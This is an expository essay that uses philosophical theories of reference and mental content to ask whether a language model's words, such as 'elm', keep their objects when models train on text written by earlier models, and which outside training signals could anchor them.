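# Keeping a language model's words tied to the world when its training text was written by earlier models

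## Background: how words get their objects, and why model-written text matters

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn to use words from very large collections of text. Until a few years ago, people had written nearly all of that text. A growing share now comes from earlier language models, partly because machine-written web pages end up in the collections and partly because developers add such text deliberately. This raises the philosophical question of what makes a model's words about anything, and whether they could stop being about it. It also raises the engineering question of how to keep a model accurate and varied when it learns from text written by earlier models. Answering one question does not settle the other, though people often assume it does.

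### Reference and deference

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing it is about, such as between "Paris" and a city or "elm" and a kind of tree. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" with a friend, Luke, who is taking a logic class and texts the same sentence. The ants' tracks are about nothing, but Luke's message is about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it is false because Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano even if he has read only one line about him and that line was wrong.

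An older family of theories holds that a name stands for whoever fits most of what the speaker believes about its bearer, which would wrongly make Luke's "Peano" mean Gödel. In *Naming and Necessity*, the philosopher Saul Kripke attacked these theories with several similar cases. Suppose a man called Schmidt had really discovered the incompleteness theorem, and Gödel had somehow got hold of the manuscript. People who know Gödel only as the discoverer would still mean Gödel, not Schmidt, by "Gödel", and their belief about him would be false.

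Kripke proposed instead that a name is linked to its object by a chain of speakers. Parents name a baby and use the name with their friends, who pass it on to others. Someone at the far end may know only that Richard Feynman was a famous physicist, may be unable to tell him from his colleague Murray Gell-Mann, and may have forgotten where they first heard the name. That person still refers to Feynman, because the chain leads back to him. Kripke added that whoever picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has started a new name, even though a causal chain links it to the emperor. Kripke called this account a better picture, but not a theory.

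Besides the chain that runs back in time, speakers rely on other people who are around now. This is deference, which means using a word with the meaning that others, usually experts, give it. In the philosopher Hilary Putnam's standard example, many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech and know only that both are trees that shed their leaves. Yet if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the sentence is false, as Mandelkern and Linzen note, so "beech" must already mean beeches when that speaker uses it. Putnam called this arrangement the division of linguistic labour. It depends on some people, such as botanists and foresters, being able to identify elms. Everyone else relies on them when using the word, much as people buy and wear gold without knowing how to test it.

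Putnam's speaker is merely ignorant, but the patient in Burge's *Individualism and the mental* (1979) has a false belief. He has had arthritis for years and believes many true things about it, but he tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and the patient accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body, pains and history of words heard and spoken, in a community where physicians and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments. There, his complaint uses the word correctly. On Burge's account, the man's thoughts also differ in that community, although nothing inside him does. What he means depends on the people around him, including those who can correct him.

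### How a language model learns its words

*From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains in non-technical terms how a language model is trained. Developers start with a corpus, a very large body of text. Most of it usually comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the public web, and they add computer code, digitised books, academic papers and Wikipedia. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the corpus, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. After "The study found that", in Barolo's example, it might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", and smaller probabilities to thousands of other tokens. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually comes next slightly more probable.

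The size of each adjustment depends on an error measure, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the real next token. For a text made of the tokens x₁ to x_T, the total error is

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

If the real next word is "participants" and the model gave it a probability of 8%, the error at that position is about 2.5 in natural logarithms. At 50%, the error would be about 0.7. The formula uses only tokens and their probabilities, so it doesn't compare a sentence about elms with an actual elm.

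A model at this stage continues texts but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further. They first use examples of instructions with good responses, and the same error measure. Early systems used roughly 13,000 human-written examples, according to Barolo, while modern collections often contain millions and mix human-written with model-written ones. Developers then train the model with rewards. In one common method, people compare several answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training shifts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. A newer method uses verifiable rewards, which are scores computed by a fixed check, such as comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution.

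Most companies publish little about these stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released every stage of one family of models, along with the data. The base model trains first on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of mostly ordinary text. It then trains on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, which already include some instruction examples, and on another 50 or 100 billion to accustom it to long documents. The team then finetunes the base model on a separate set of instruction examples, then on comparisons of better and worse answers, and finally with verifiable rewards. Well over nine tenths of the base model's training text therefore belongs to the first stage, and most uses of a word like "elm" will come from there.

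### Where the world enters

A language model is trained only on text, but much of that text depends on the things it describes. Someone looked at an elm leaf, saw that it was lopsided at the base, and wrote that down. Field guide writers repeated it, gardeners put it on websites, and a crawler collected the pages. Training on those pages makes "lopsided" more probable after "the base of an elm leaf is". Elms have therefore affected the model's weights through the people who saw them and wrote about them.

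Mandelkern and Linzen build on this to argue that each word in a model's input has a history of use that connects it to things in the world, so the input is more than a set of shapes. If one line about Peano is enough for Luke to refer to Peano, the same line might be enough for a model. They leave open whether a model counts as a member of the speech community. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that deference can replace the intentions that models lack. On either view, a model that learns from text alone is at best like the speaker who cannot tell an elm from a beech, because it depends on other people having observed the things the text describes.

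### When models learn from models

That dependence was harmless while people wrote the corpus. For Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026), researchers used a detection program to check 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl for signs of machine authorship. Developers train on crawls of this kind. They also deliberately add model-written text, meaning text that a language model generated or substantially rewrote. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training material. The instruction examples that Ettinger and colleagues used include synthetic ones with long passages of reasoning.

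Suppose a first model learns the word "elm" from text by botanists and gardeners, and people publish its output on gardening sites. A second model learns part of its usage from those sites, and a third learns part of its usage from the second. Each step looks like ordinary deference, since a learner that cannot identify the tree adopts the usage of its source. But Putnam's speakers can pass a question about a doubtful tree along until it reaches a botanist, while here the question may only reach another model-written text. This is circular deference, in which models take their usage from model-written text and nobody in the loop can identify the thing.

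Kripke described a human version of this danger. If I use "Gödel" to mean the man Joe thinks proved the incompleteness theorem, and Joe uses it to mean the man Harry thinks proved it, the references may be circular and never pick anyone out. Similarly, if everyone uses "Gödel" to mean the man commonly credited with the theorem, nothing yet determines who that man is. Nobody in Kripke's circle fixes the referent independently, but people who knew elms used the word for centuries before any model did, and their writing is still in the training corpora. A model's deference can therefore be more or less circular, and the degree can vary from word to word.

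The proposed remedies all add an outside signal, which is an input to training or use whose content depends on something other than the text the model imitates. An outside signal is an anchor if it helps fix or preserve what the model's words refer to. Developers can keep archives from before language models became common and continue training on them. They can use a verifier, such as a person, a program or another model, to accept or reject new text before it enters the corpus. They can reward answers that pass a fixed check, such as a comparison with a known solution or a test that runs the model's code. They can also reward forecasts and actions according to what happens afterwards. Retrieval systems can add documents from chosen sources to the model's input before it answers. Training can also include images, sound and robot movements, so that, for example, the word "elm" appears alongside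 photographs of elms.

### Lost reference, falsehood and lost variety

Whether any of these helps depends on which of three things has gone wrong. The first is that a word loses its object, because it comes to refer to something else or to nothing in particular. Kripke's example is "Santa Claus". A causal chain may well run from the name back to a historical saint, but children who use the name today are probably not talking about him.

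A false sentence is a different problem from a word that has lost its object. "Elms bear acorns" is false because it is about elms. If "elm" had drifted to mean oaks, the same sentence would be true. Likewise, the patient's complaint is mistaken in his own community but correct in the one Burge imagined. A count of errors therefore cannot by itself show that a model's words have lost their objects, because anyone who marks the sentence about acorns as wrong has already taken "elm" to mean elms.

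The range of what gets said may also narrow while every sentence stays true. Suppose all new pages on elms described them only as tall shade trees that suffer from Dutch elm disease. Those pages would leave out the wych elm, the corky twigs of some species and the old use of elm wood for water pipes. Engineers use the term model collapse for the loss of variety and accuracy that can follow when developers repeatedly train models on model-written data. Evidence of collapse is a good reason to worry about what a model will get wrong or leave out, but the word "elm" may still refer to elms in the output of a model that produces only three claims about them, one of them false.

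## Deciding whether copied text can lose what its words refer to

An outside signal can protect reference only if copying puts reference at risk, and philosophers disagree about whether it does. We can test all their theories on the same loop, in which model 1 learns the word "elm" from people who know the trees, and models 2 to n learn mostly from earlier models' output. Does "elm" still refer to elms when model n uses it, and if not, would a signal from outside the loop help?

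### How long a chain can be

Mandelkern and Linzen offer the best case that words can keep their reference when models train on text written by earlier models. They argue that because a speaker, Luke, can refer to Peano while knowing nothing true about him, a word's reference must come from its natural history, meaning the links between a community's use of the word and the thing it refers to. The words in training text have such histories. So if a model's use of a word continues that history in the right way, the word refers, regardless of what beliefs or experience the model lacks.

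They support the claim about history with Putnam's Twin Earth, an imaginary planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H2O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets believed the same things about what they called "water", but the word referred to H2O here and to XYZ there. The only relevant difference seems to be which liquid people had been using the word for.

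On this view, the length of the loop doesn't affect what words refer to. If model 1's use of "elm" continues the botanists' use, and each later model's use continues the previous model's, then model 40's "elm" refers to the same trees. Most of what model 40 produces about elms may be false by then, but it will still be about elms.

The argument is less secure if, as Kripke held, whoever picks up a name must intend to keep its reference. Mandelkern and Linzen reject a strong version of this condition, on which speakers must intend to refer to whatever fits their beliefs, because it would make Luke refer to Gödel. They find a weaker version more plausible, which requires only an implicit intention to follow the community's use. A child can have this intention without being able to explain it. They leave open whether a language model can have it too.

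Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), argues that the names a model uses refer even if the model has no mental states. Koch points out that Kripke's condition can be read as requiring an intention to match the earlier use of a name, or only as requiring no intention to depart from it. The owner who names an aardvark Napoleon fails the condition on both readings. A system with no intentions fails it on the first reading but meets it on the second. Most philosophers take Kripke to require the intention when someone learns the name, but some require it at every later use. For a model, the condition would apply to training on the first view and to each output on the second.

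On either reading, a long loop is no worse than a short one. If the condition requires something models lack, the chain already breaks at model 1, which learned directly from people, and removing model-written text from the archive would not fix it. If models can meet the condition, model n can meet it as well as model 1.

Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, accepts the break at model 1, denying that a model's uses of names belong to human chains of communication. Wheeler looks instead to design intention to give the model's outputs meaning and truth. Each model's builders, not its training text, would then determine what its words are about. But Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, give a reason to doubt that builders can do this. The designers of a station departure board decided what its words would report, but nobody who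 built a chatbot decided that "those pieces" in one of its replies should refer to a particular user's essays.

### Water, oxygen and what history leaves out

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, rejects what he calls naive externalism, the claim that a word's natural history alone settles its reference. He rejects it even for words used by people. Mandelkern and Linzen don't explicitly endorse the claim, but Ostertag thinks their optimism depends on it.

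The argument starts from the contrastive theory of explanation, which holds that every question of the form "why P?" is short for "why P rather than Q?". A proper answer cites a difference maker, a cause of P with no counterpart in the history of the alternative. For example, paresis is a late complication of syphilis that develops only in people who go untreated, and only in about one in ten of them. Untreated syphilis therefore does not fully explain why John got paresis, but it is a good answer to why he got it and his friends José and Maryan did not, if he had untreated syphilis and they didn't.

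Ostertag then asks two such questions about "water". The first is why it refers to H2O and not to XYZ. H2O is part of the word's history on Earth and XYZ is not, which is a good difference maker. The second is why it refers to H2O and not to oxygen. The word's history can't explain this, because every sample of water that anyone ever pointed at also contained oxygen.

A naive externalist can try to find a finer difference, and Ostertag goes through the options:

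- The word traces back to H2O, perhaps to an occasion when someone first named it. But it traces back to oxygen as well, which was present on the same occasion.
- Speakers defer to their community. But the community as a whole cannot defer to itself.
- Speakers defer to chemists, who use "water" when H2O is present. But oxygen is present too whenever they do so.
- Chemists use "water" only for pure samples of H2O, and they have no such habit with pure oxygen. But chemists also ask for a glass of drinking water, which isn't pure.
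- Speakers defer only to what chemists say in scientific exchanges. But then something must explain how ordinary speakers defer to just those uses, and naive externalism has given up the beliefs and abilities that might explain it. Chemists' scientific usage also varies. Someone topping up a warm water bath will accept the normal mix of isotopes, and the same person running an isotope-sensitive experiment may not.

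The same problem arises for "elm". Every elm that people have called by that name was also a tree, a plant with toothed leaves, and a member of one particular elm species, so the word's history alone does not explain why it covers all elms and no oaks. People presumably settle this through what they intend, or through which trees they are prepared to group together. If model 1 cannot acquire that from the text, its "elm" refers to nothing definite, and the same is true of the later models, though adding more of them does not make the problem worse.

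The argument shows only that history is not the whole explanation, and a defender of the chain can accept that. The defender might say that people drew the line between water and oxygen long ago, and that later users inherit the result without drawing it again. Luke, after all, does nothing to make "Peano" refer to the man and not to the man's left hand. Ostertag agrees that a model's words could in principle refer if models could have the right intentions, or if reference did not require deference, but has doubts about both. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly objects that an appeal to history doesn't explain what inside a model lets the inherited reference guide its behaviour. Theories based on what an internal state carries information about, and on what training selected it for, are meant to explain this.

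### Madagascar and the dominant source

In a 1973 paper, Gareth Evans accepted that causes matter to reference but argued that a chain of speakers can lead back to the wrong thing. His example was "Madagascar", which had once been a name for part of the African mainland. *The Vagaries of Reference* (Michaelson 2022) simplifies the story. Marco Polo picks up the name from sailors and intends to use it as they do, but he comes to believe the place is an island and passes that belief on in his book. Mapmakers then draw a large island off the east coast and label it Madagascar. Around 1500 a Portuguese captain, Diogo Dias, loses his course, finds an island roughly where his map shows one, and calls it Madagascar. In fact, Dias's crew first called the island Saint Lawrence, and *Madagascar revisited* (Burgess 2014) dates the decisive shift to the sixteenth century.

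Everyone in the story meant to keep the old reference, so the chain from today's "Madagascar" leads back to the mainland. But the name now refers to the island, so a theory on which an unbroken chain always preserves reference must be wrong.

Polo's position was rather like a language model's. He took a word from other people's reports, never saw the place, and passed on a false description that others relied on.

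Evans proposed that a speaker attaches a body of information to each name, often from several sources, and that the name usually refers to the dominant source of that information, even if the information is false. On this view, "Madagascar" refers to the island because nearly everything people now attach to the name came from it. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever applied this idea to AI in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). They argued that theories of reference have too much human psychology built into them. On their version, a system can denote the dominant causal source of the relevant information it received in training, and it needs no intentions to do so.

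If most of that information comes from models, what the word refers to depends on what counts as a source. When model 2 repeats what a botanist wrote about elm leaves, the information still comes from elms, and the model only passes it on, as Polo's book did. So even if models wrote 99% of the sentences about elms in a corpus, elms could still be the dominant source. Details that the models get wrong are different. Some come from something else, as when a model attaches the acorns and lobed leaves of oaks to the word "elm". If such details came to dominate, Evans's account would imply that "elm" in those models refers to oaks. Other details come from no tree at all, because the model made them up. A word whose information is mostly invented is better understood as referring to nothing, as with the children's "Santa Claus", since it would be absurd to say that "elm" then refers to the computers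 that produced the information.

A little arithmetic shows how an outside signal would matter here. Suppose all of model 1's information about elms comes from elms, and each later model replaces a tenth of what it takes over with details that come from oaks. After k copies, the share that comes from elms is 0.9ᵏ, which falls below a half at the seventh copy. Now suppose instead that each model takes a tenth of its information from people who know elms, and the rest from the previous model with the same rate of error. The share s then follows

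sₖ₊₁ = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × sₖ

and it settles at about 0.53. If people supply a fifth, it settles at about 0.71. These rates are invented, and a half is only a stand-in for dominance. Michaelson complains that Evans's theory needs a complicated voting scheme, with details that someone would still have to fill in. But on any such scheme a steady supply of information from elms can stop a slide that would otherwise continue.

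Hattiangadi and Schoubye object to the whole approach. They note that millions of people are called Muhammad, but a model has one encoding of the name. Either that encoding has no dominant source, or its dominant source is a famous boxer, in which case a bank's chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score is talking about the boxer. They also doubt that having a dominant cause makes something a representation, since most effects don't represent their causes. The first objection is weaker because, although a model starts with one encoding of a name, its later stages compute a different representation of it in each context, so they can distinguish the boxer from the bank's customer.

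Another reply to Evans, by the philosopher Michael Devitt, makes the loop look safer. As Michaelson describes it, an initial act of naming fixes a name's reference, and later uses reinforce it as long as the thoughts behind them are about the same object. Uses prompted by seeing a different object weaken the old reference, and after enough of them the name refers to the new object instead. A model that works only with text never sees an oak, so its mistakes cannot shift the reference of "elm" to oaks in this way. People would have to start calling oaks "elms". They might do so if, for example, a nursery relied on a model-written guide that described elms as having acorns, and sold oak saplings as elms to customers who had never seen an elm.

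On Michaelson's own account, it may take time to find out whether this has happened. Louis Armstrong's improvised vocals on "Heebie Jeebies" were the first scat singing only because other musicians took up the style. Similarly, whether the nursery's label is a mistake or the start of a new use depends partly on whether people go on to use "elm" to coordinate their thoughts and actions around those trees. Researchers looking for such a change should therefore study how people use the word when they deal with trees, as well as what models write.

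### When the experts ask the model

Circular deference is most damaging to Putnam's division of linguistic labour, which depends on somebody being able to recognise an elm. People who only defer to one another, like those in Kripke's circle talking about "Gödel", can pass on a word's reference but cannot create it. The reference must come from earlier users or from new contact with the thing itself.

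People and models do not defer only to one another while botanists still examine trees. But suppose that foresters lose the skill of identifying elms and ask a model instead, and that the model learned the word mostly from other models. A gardener's question about a doubtful tree would then go no further than the model. Ostertag's point that a community cannot defer to itself applies here, with the models counted as part of the community.

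Much depends on how the experts rely on the model. A botanist who sends a leaf for genetic testing relies on a machine whose answer depends on the leaf. Together, the botanist and the machine can tell elms from other trees, which may be all that Putnam's condition needs. A model that answers from a photograph could serve the same purpose if its answers vary with the tree. A botanist who only repeats a model's description of elms adds nothing to the ability to tell them apart. The term "prime number" is less at risk of losing its reference than "elm", because anyone who knows the definition can test a number by division without asking an expert.

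It is less clear that "elm" would lose its reference if no one could identify elms any more. Botanists still argue about which species ancient writers called silphium, and they assume that the name referred to a real plant and that the evidence might reveal which. Mandelkern and Linzen likewise explain Putnam's example only partly by deference, and partly by the historical use of "beech" for beeches. "Elm" would keep its reference without the experts if such history is enough by itself, but not if deference has to end with a living expert. Either way, we would lose our ability to check claims about elms.

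Burge's arthritis case suggests that a word could change its meaning rather than lose it. If the patient's physicians took their usage from models that applied "arthritis" more widely, and dictionaries followed, his community would become the one Burge imagined, where his complaint is correct. The models' mistake would become standard usage, and a check that compared models with current dictionaries would find nothing wrong.

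### Whether there was anything to lose

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that an expression has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions. They conclude that language models' outputs are meaningless because the models lack those intentions. On this view, text copied from model to model cannot lose its reference, because the models' words never referred to anything.

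Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with an example of ambiguity, in which Sita mistakes a piece of sports equipment for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window", though everyone else can see what it is. They expect most people to judge that she said something false, even though the other reading would make her sentence true. They conclude that her intention at least partly determines what "bat" means here. They extend this to all words, because any string of marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages, and something about the speaker has to tie it to one of them. The intention can be implicit. Sita only needs to have a concept of the animal that is linked to the word, and to speak because of a thought containing that concept.

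They deny that models have anything similar. They point out that tokens do not follow units of meaning and that the model learns only to predict tokens. They also imagine a language, English*, with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its speakers produced the same text as English speakers, a model trained on that text would end up with the same weights and outputs as one trained on English.

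Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the obvious reply that models can defer, as Luke does. The reply relies on a principle they call weak deference, which holds that a word has its conventional meaning for anyone who acquired it by interacting with a community that uses it with that meaning. They argue that this principle is too weak because deferring requires an intention to defer, which the aardvark's owner lacked. An ordinary learner such as Luke has formed a concept of Peano from what he read, and uses the name because of that concept. They argue that models form no such concepts. They accept that Sita can repeat someone else's remark about a bat without knowing which kind it was, but in that case the original speaker's intention determines the meaning.

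If they are right, the link between words and the world breaks at model 1, and better training text cannot repair it. They think readers still learn from the output because they interpret it as if a competent speaker had written it. People can also restore meaning. A gardener who reads a model's paragraph on elms, agrees with it and posts it as her own advice is using the words with her own intentions. Two identical pages in a corpus could then differ in whether they mean anything, depending on who published them and how.

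Stone and Stojnić reject the first premise for people as well as for models. When someone speaks, several related words become active in memory, and the speaker sometimes says the wrong one. A speaker who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may say "Rats belong to the family Felidae". That sentence is false, and would lose a point in a quiz, so "rats" meant rats even though the speaker didn't intend to use the word. On their account, a word's meaning depends on which item the speaker's mental vocabulary supplied, and whether that item's history leads back to the coining of the word. They would therefore count the aardvark's "Napoleon" as a new word with the same spelling.

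Stone and Stojnić argue that language models select words in the same sense. Training moves the model's representation of "racket" in one direction when it appears near words such as "tennis" and "serve", and in another when it appears near words such as "din" and "banging", until the model handles the two uses as different words. The model only has to act in accord with a community's conventions, not join in them, much as a chess program's outputs count as moves although the program does not intend to follow the rules. Cappelen and Dever now defend a bolder position, that ChatGPT is a full linguistic agent with beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić see no need for this position, and object that Cappelen and Dever never explain what a communicative intention in ChatGPT would be.

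Neither side's examples settle the matter. Sita intended the word for the animal and also selected it, so both accounts predict that what she said was false. The person who said "rats" still intended to speak English and to talk about animals, so the slip shows that a word can have its meaning without a matching intention, but not what happens when the speaker has no intentions at all. The argument then depends largely on the comparison with the chess program, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye would dispute that this comparison can support it.

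On Stone and Stojnić's account, training models on earlier models' text over many generations is mostly harmless to reference, with one possible exception. A model distinguishes the two words spelled "racket" by their contexts. If model-written text gradually lost the contexts in which one of them appears, a later model might stop distinguishing them, and it would then be unclear which word it was producing and therefore what that word referred to.

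### When reference needs an anchor

For an old and common word like "elm", an anchor is irrelevant to reference on the chain view, because people who knew elms started the chain, and nearly irrelevant for Stone and Stojnić. An outside signal is still useful for accuracy. An anchor is also irrelevant to reference for Hattiangadi and Schoubye, but only because no addition to the training text would supply the missing intentions. Labelled photographs might come closer, since "elm" would appear with different pictures in English and English*, and models of the two languages would no longer end up the same. More text of the same kind wouldn't solve Ostertag's problem either, because a signal would have to separate elms from the other things that were always present with them.

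On Evans's account, an anchor is helpful, and it is necessary if errors build up faster than information from elms comes in. On Putnam's condition, an anchor is necessary if the condition requires living experts and those experts have come to depend on the loop. "Madagascar" is the best reason to take these possibilities seriously, because it is a real name that changed what it referred to, while most of the other cases are imaginary. But its new referent was a place that people visited and needed a name for. As long as people plant, fell and study elms, even a large amount of bad model-written text is unlikely to stop "elm" from referring to elms.

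New names lack this protection. For instance, forecasters reuse each list of Atlantic storm names every six years, so older text may well contain the name of a storm that formed in 2026, attached to a different storm. At most, a list published in advance could fix the name by description, as belonging to whichever storm came next that season, which Kripke's picture allows. But no model could learn from the list where the storm went or what it destroyed. That information has to enter the loop through a report from someone who tracked the storm.

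## Questions to ask of any outside signal

A report from someone who tracked a storm can be in a training corpus without affecting the model's words, if training does nothing with it. Theories about names and communities of speakers don't explain how training uses the report, because a training signal acts on numbers inside a program. Theories in philosophy of mind start from internal states instead, such as a pattern of brain activity, and try to explain how they can be about an edge or a predator. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) applies these theories to language models. On this account, what a state is about depends partly on why training kept it, so the choice of training signal bears directly on reference.

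### Harnad's dictionary and five kinds of grounding

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything except to the people who read them. He imagined someone who knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more Chinese characters, never to the things they refer to. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He proposed connecting the symbols to sensory representations, such as images of an object's shape.

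The programs Harnad had in mind followed explicit rules for symbols. Language models instead turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and transform the vectors with arithmetic shaped by training. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the same worry arises for vectors. They ask whether a model's states and outputs have intrinsic meaning, which doesn't depend on anybody's interpretation. A photocopy gets its meaning from whoever wrote the original, but a model mostly produces sentences nobody has written before, so most of its output can't get its meaning that way. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that models understand anything or have minds.

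"Grounding" has several uses in this debate, and Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five of them:

- Referential grounding connects a word or an internal state to the thing it is about, such as "elm" to elms.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to representations from the senses or of movement, such as the look of elm bark. This was Harnad's proposal.
- Relational grounding connects it to other words, such as "tree" and "leaf".
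- Communicative grounding is what two speakers do when they make sure they are talking about the same tree.
- Epistemic grounding connects it to stored information, such as a botanical database.

Only referential grounding connects the learner's words to the world. The other four kinds connect one representation to another and leave open how either refers to a real object such as a tree. A stored image of an elm needs something to make it about elms, just as the word does. This is why Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that images and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They make one exception, for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of the inferences they license. *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (Cojocariu, 2026) argues that the problem remains unsolved, but agrees that only the referential sense is relevant to it. A company that describes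 a chatbot as "grounded" in a set of documents usually means epistemic grounding, which is a claim about where the answers come from.

### Information and selection

In *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics*, Godfrey-Smith distinguishes two main sources of the theories that Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on. Fred Dretske and others began with correlation and information. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, and a brain state might carry information about an edge in the same way. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau began with biological function, and their approach is called teleosemantics.

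Information is too common to explain meaning by itself, since every effect carries information about its cause. Explaining meaning by information alone also cannot account for mistakes. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) gives a version of a well-known problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose dogs usually trigger a certain state, and a horse in poor light triggers it too. If the state is about whatever triggers it, then it is about dogs and badly lit horses, so its response to the horse was not a mistake.

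Something can have a function and still fail to perform it. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood, and a heart that stops pumping still has that function. Similarly, some cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges. When they fire at the edges people seem to see in the illusion called Kanizsa's triangle, they misrepresent, because those edges aren't there. Functions can also come from learning within one lifetime, as in Nicholas Shea's theory, so the approach can extend to trained models.

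The final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), combines the two ideas. A state refers to a thing if it has the right causal and informational relation to that thing (the information condition) and a history of selection gave it the function of carrying that information (the selection condition).

Language models meet the information condition through the people who wrote their training text. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this with testimony, which lets people who have never been near enriched uranium have thoughts about it. The condition is easy enough to meet that a long loop of models may meet it too, as long as some of what the botanists wrote survives in the text.

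The selection condition is harder to meet, because the immediate task in training is to predict the next token, and success at that depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that training can give a model further functions, and their clearest case is fine-tuning for accuracy. Suppose developers train a model on the preferences of people asked to choose the more truthful of its answers. If these judges prefer an answer that correctly describes the base of an elm leaf, training strengthens the internal states that helped to produce it, because those states carried correct information about elms. That reason becomes part of the model's selection history, which is the record of which internal states training strengthened and why. The model can still make mistakes after such training, but its states now have the function of carrying correct information about elms, and facts about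 elms determine whether they succeed.

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) draws a similar contrast. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, each adjustment is driven by how probable a word is given the words before it. If most pages said that elms bear acorns, this stage would teach the model to say so too. Fine-tuning with human feedback, by contrast, tends to select against answers because they are unsuitable.

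Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about prediction alone. They argue that there are far more ways to describe a situation than situations, so a model may predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising phrases. This is most plausible where strict rules govern the text, and experiments on models that predict moves in board games support it. Ordinary writing about trees has few such rules, so their case that a model's word "elm" is tied to elms rests mainly on fine-tuning.

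Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that fine-tuning, a "relatively marginal procedure", should make the difference between meaning and its absence, when models are already impressive before it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that what makes a model impressive need not be what makes its states meaningful, since very simple organisms can have meaningful states. This reply is fair, but their claim is limited because they accept that fine-tuning gives states the function of tracking the world only in the domains where it emphasised accuracy. If no judge ever ranked an answer about elms, it is unclear why the model's states should have acquired the function of tracking elms.

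Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that fine-tuning, too, only trains a model to produce likely sequences of tokens, so any implicit beliefs the model has are about tokens. That may correctly describe what training adjusts. But evolution, described at the same level, only changes how common certain genes are, and hearts still have the function of pumping blood. The selection condition is about why some states became stronger than others, which a description of the adjustments leaves out.

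A stranger consequence is that two identical models could differ in what they refer to. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a "Swampman", an exact copy of a person created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly imagine a model that has never seen any data but whose random starting numbers happen to match those of a fully trained model. They hold that its states would refer to nothing, although even brief fine-tuning could start to change that. If they are right, a model's answers alone cannot show that the selection condition is met, so anyone checking has to find out how the model was trained.

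### The tree, the word or the verdict

Under the selection condition, a state is about what training kept it for, but a reward depends on a chain of events. For example, an elm affects a botanist, who writes a description. A judge reads the description, or remembers something like it, and approves an answer. The reward often comes from a second model that predicts such approvals. The fine-tuning itself doesn't have to involve a tree at any step, so the rewarded state might be about elms, the words that usually go with "elm", or what the judge will approve.

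*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) argues that states in a model that has only been pre-trained represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs, as annotators and writers express them. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly holds that models learn patterns in how people describe the world, without access to the patterns in the world itself. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, concludes that a model represents a class of appropriate text, and that its makers construct this class.

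Philosophers developing theories of content faced this problem long before language models existed. A certain brain state helps a frog snap at flies. That state could be about flies, food or small dark moving dots, since all three were present when it helped the frog's ancestors eat.

Millikan determines what a signal is about by looking at whatever uses it. Papineau illustrates this in *Teleosemantics* with monkeys that run into the trees when they hear one alarm call, look up when they hear another, and look down when they hear a third. The calls are about leopards, eagles and snakes respectively, because those are the animals for which each response is appropriate. Running up a tree helps if there is a leopard, but is wasted effort if something only looks like one.

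For a language model, this answer depends on whose success matters. If a gardener acts on the model's advice and the result feeds back into training, success depends on whether the tree is an elm. But when the only feedback is a judge's approval, success depends on that approval, which may well be the content under the theory.

Coelho Mollo and Millière don't try to settle which link a state represents. They treat theories of content as scientific explanations, and think the traditional worries about determinacy are misguided on this approach. A state would then be about whatever best explains the system's successes and failures. They also allow that a model's contents may be partly "alien" and fail to match human concepts. Leaving the link unsettled is reasonable for a theorist, but anyone choosing a training signal still needs to know whether it favours the tree or the verdict.

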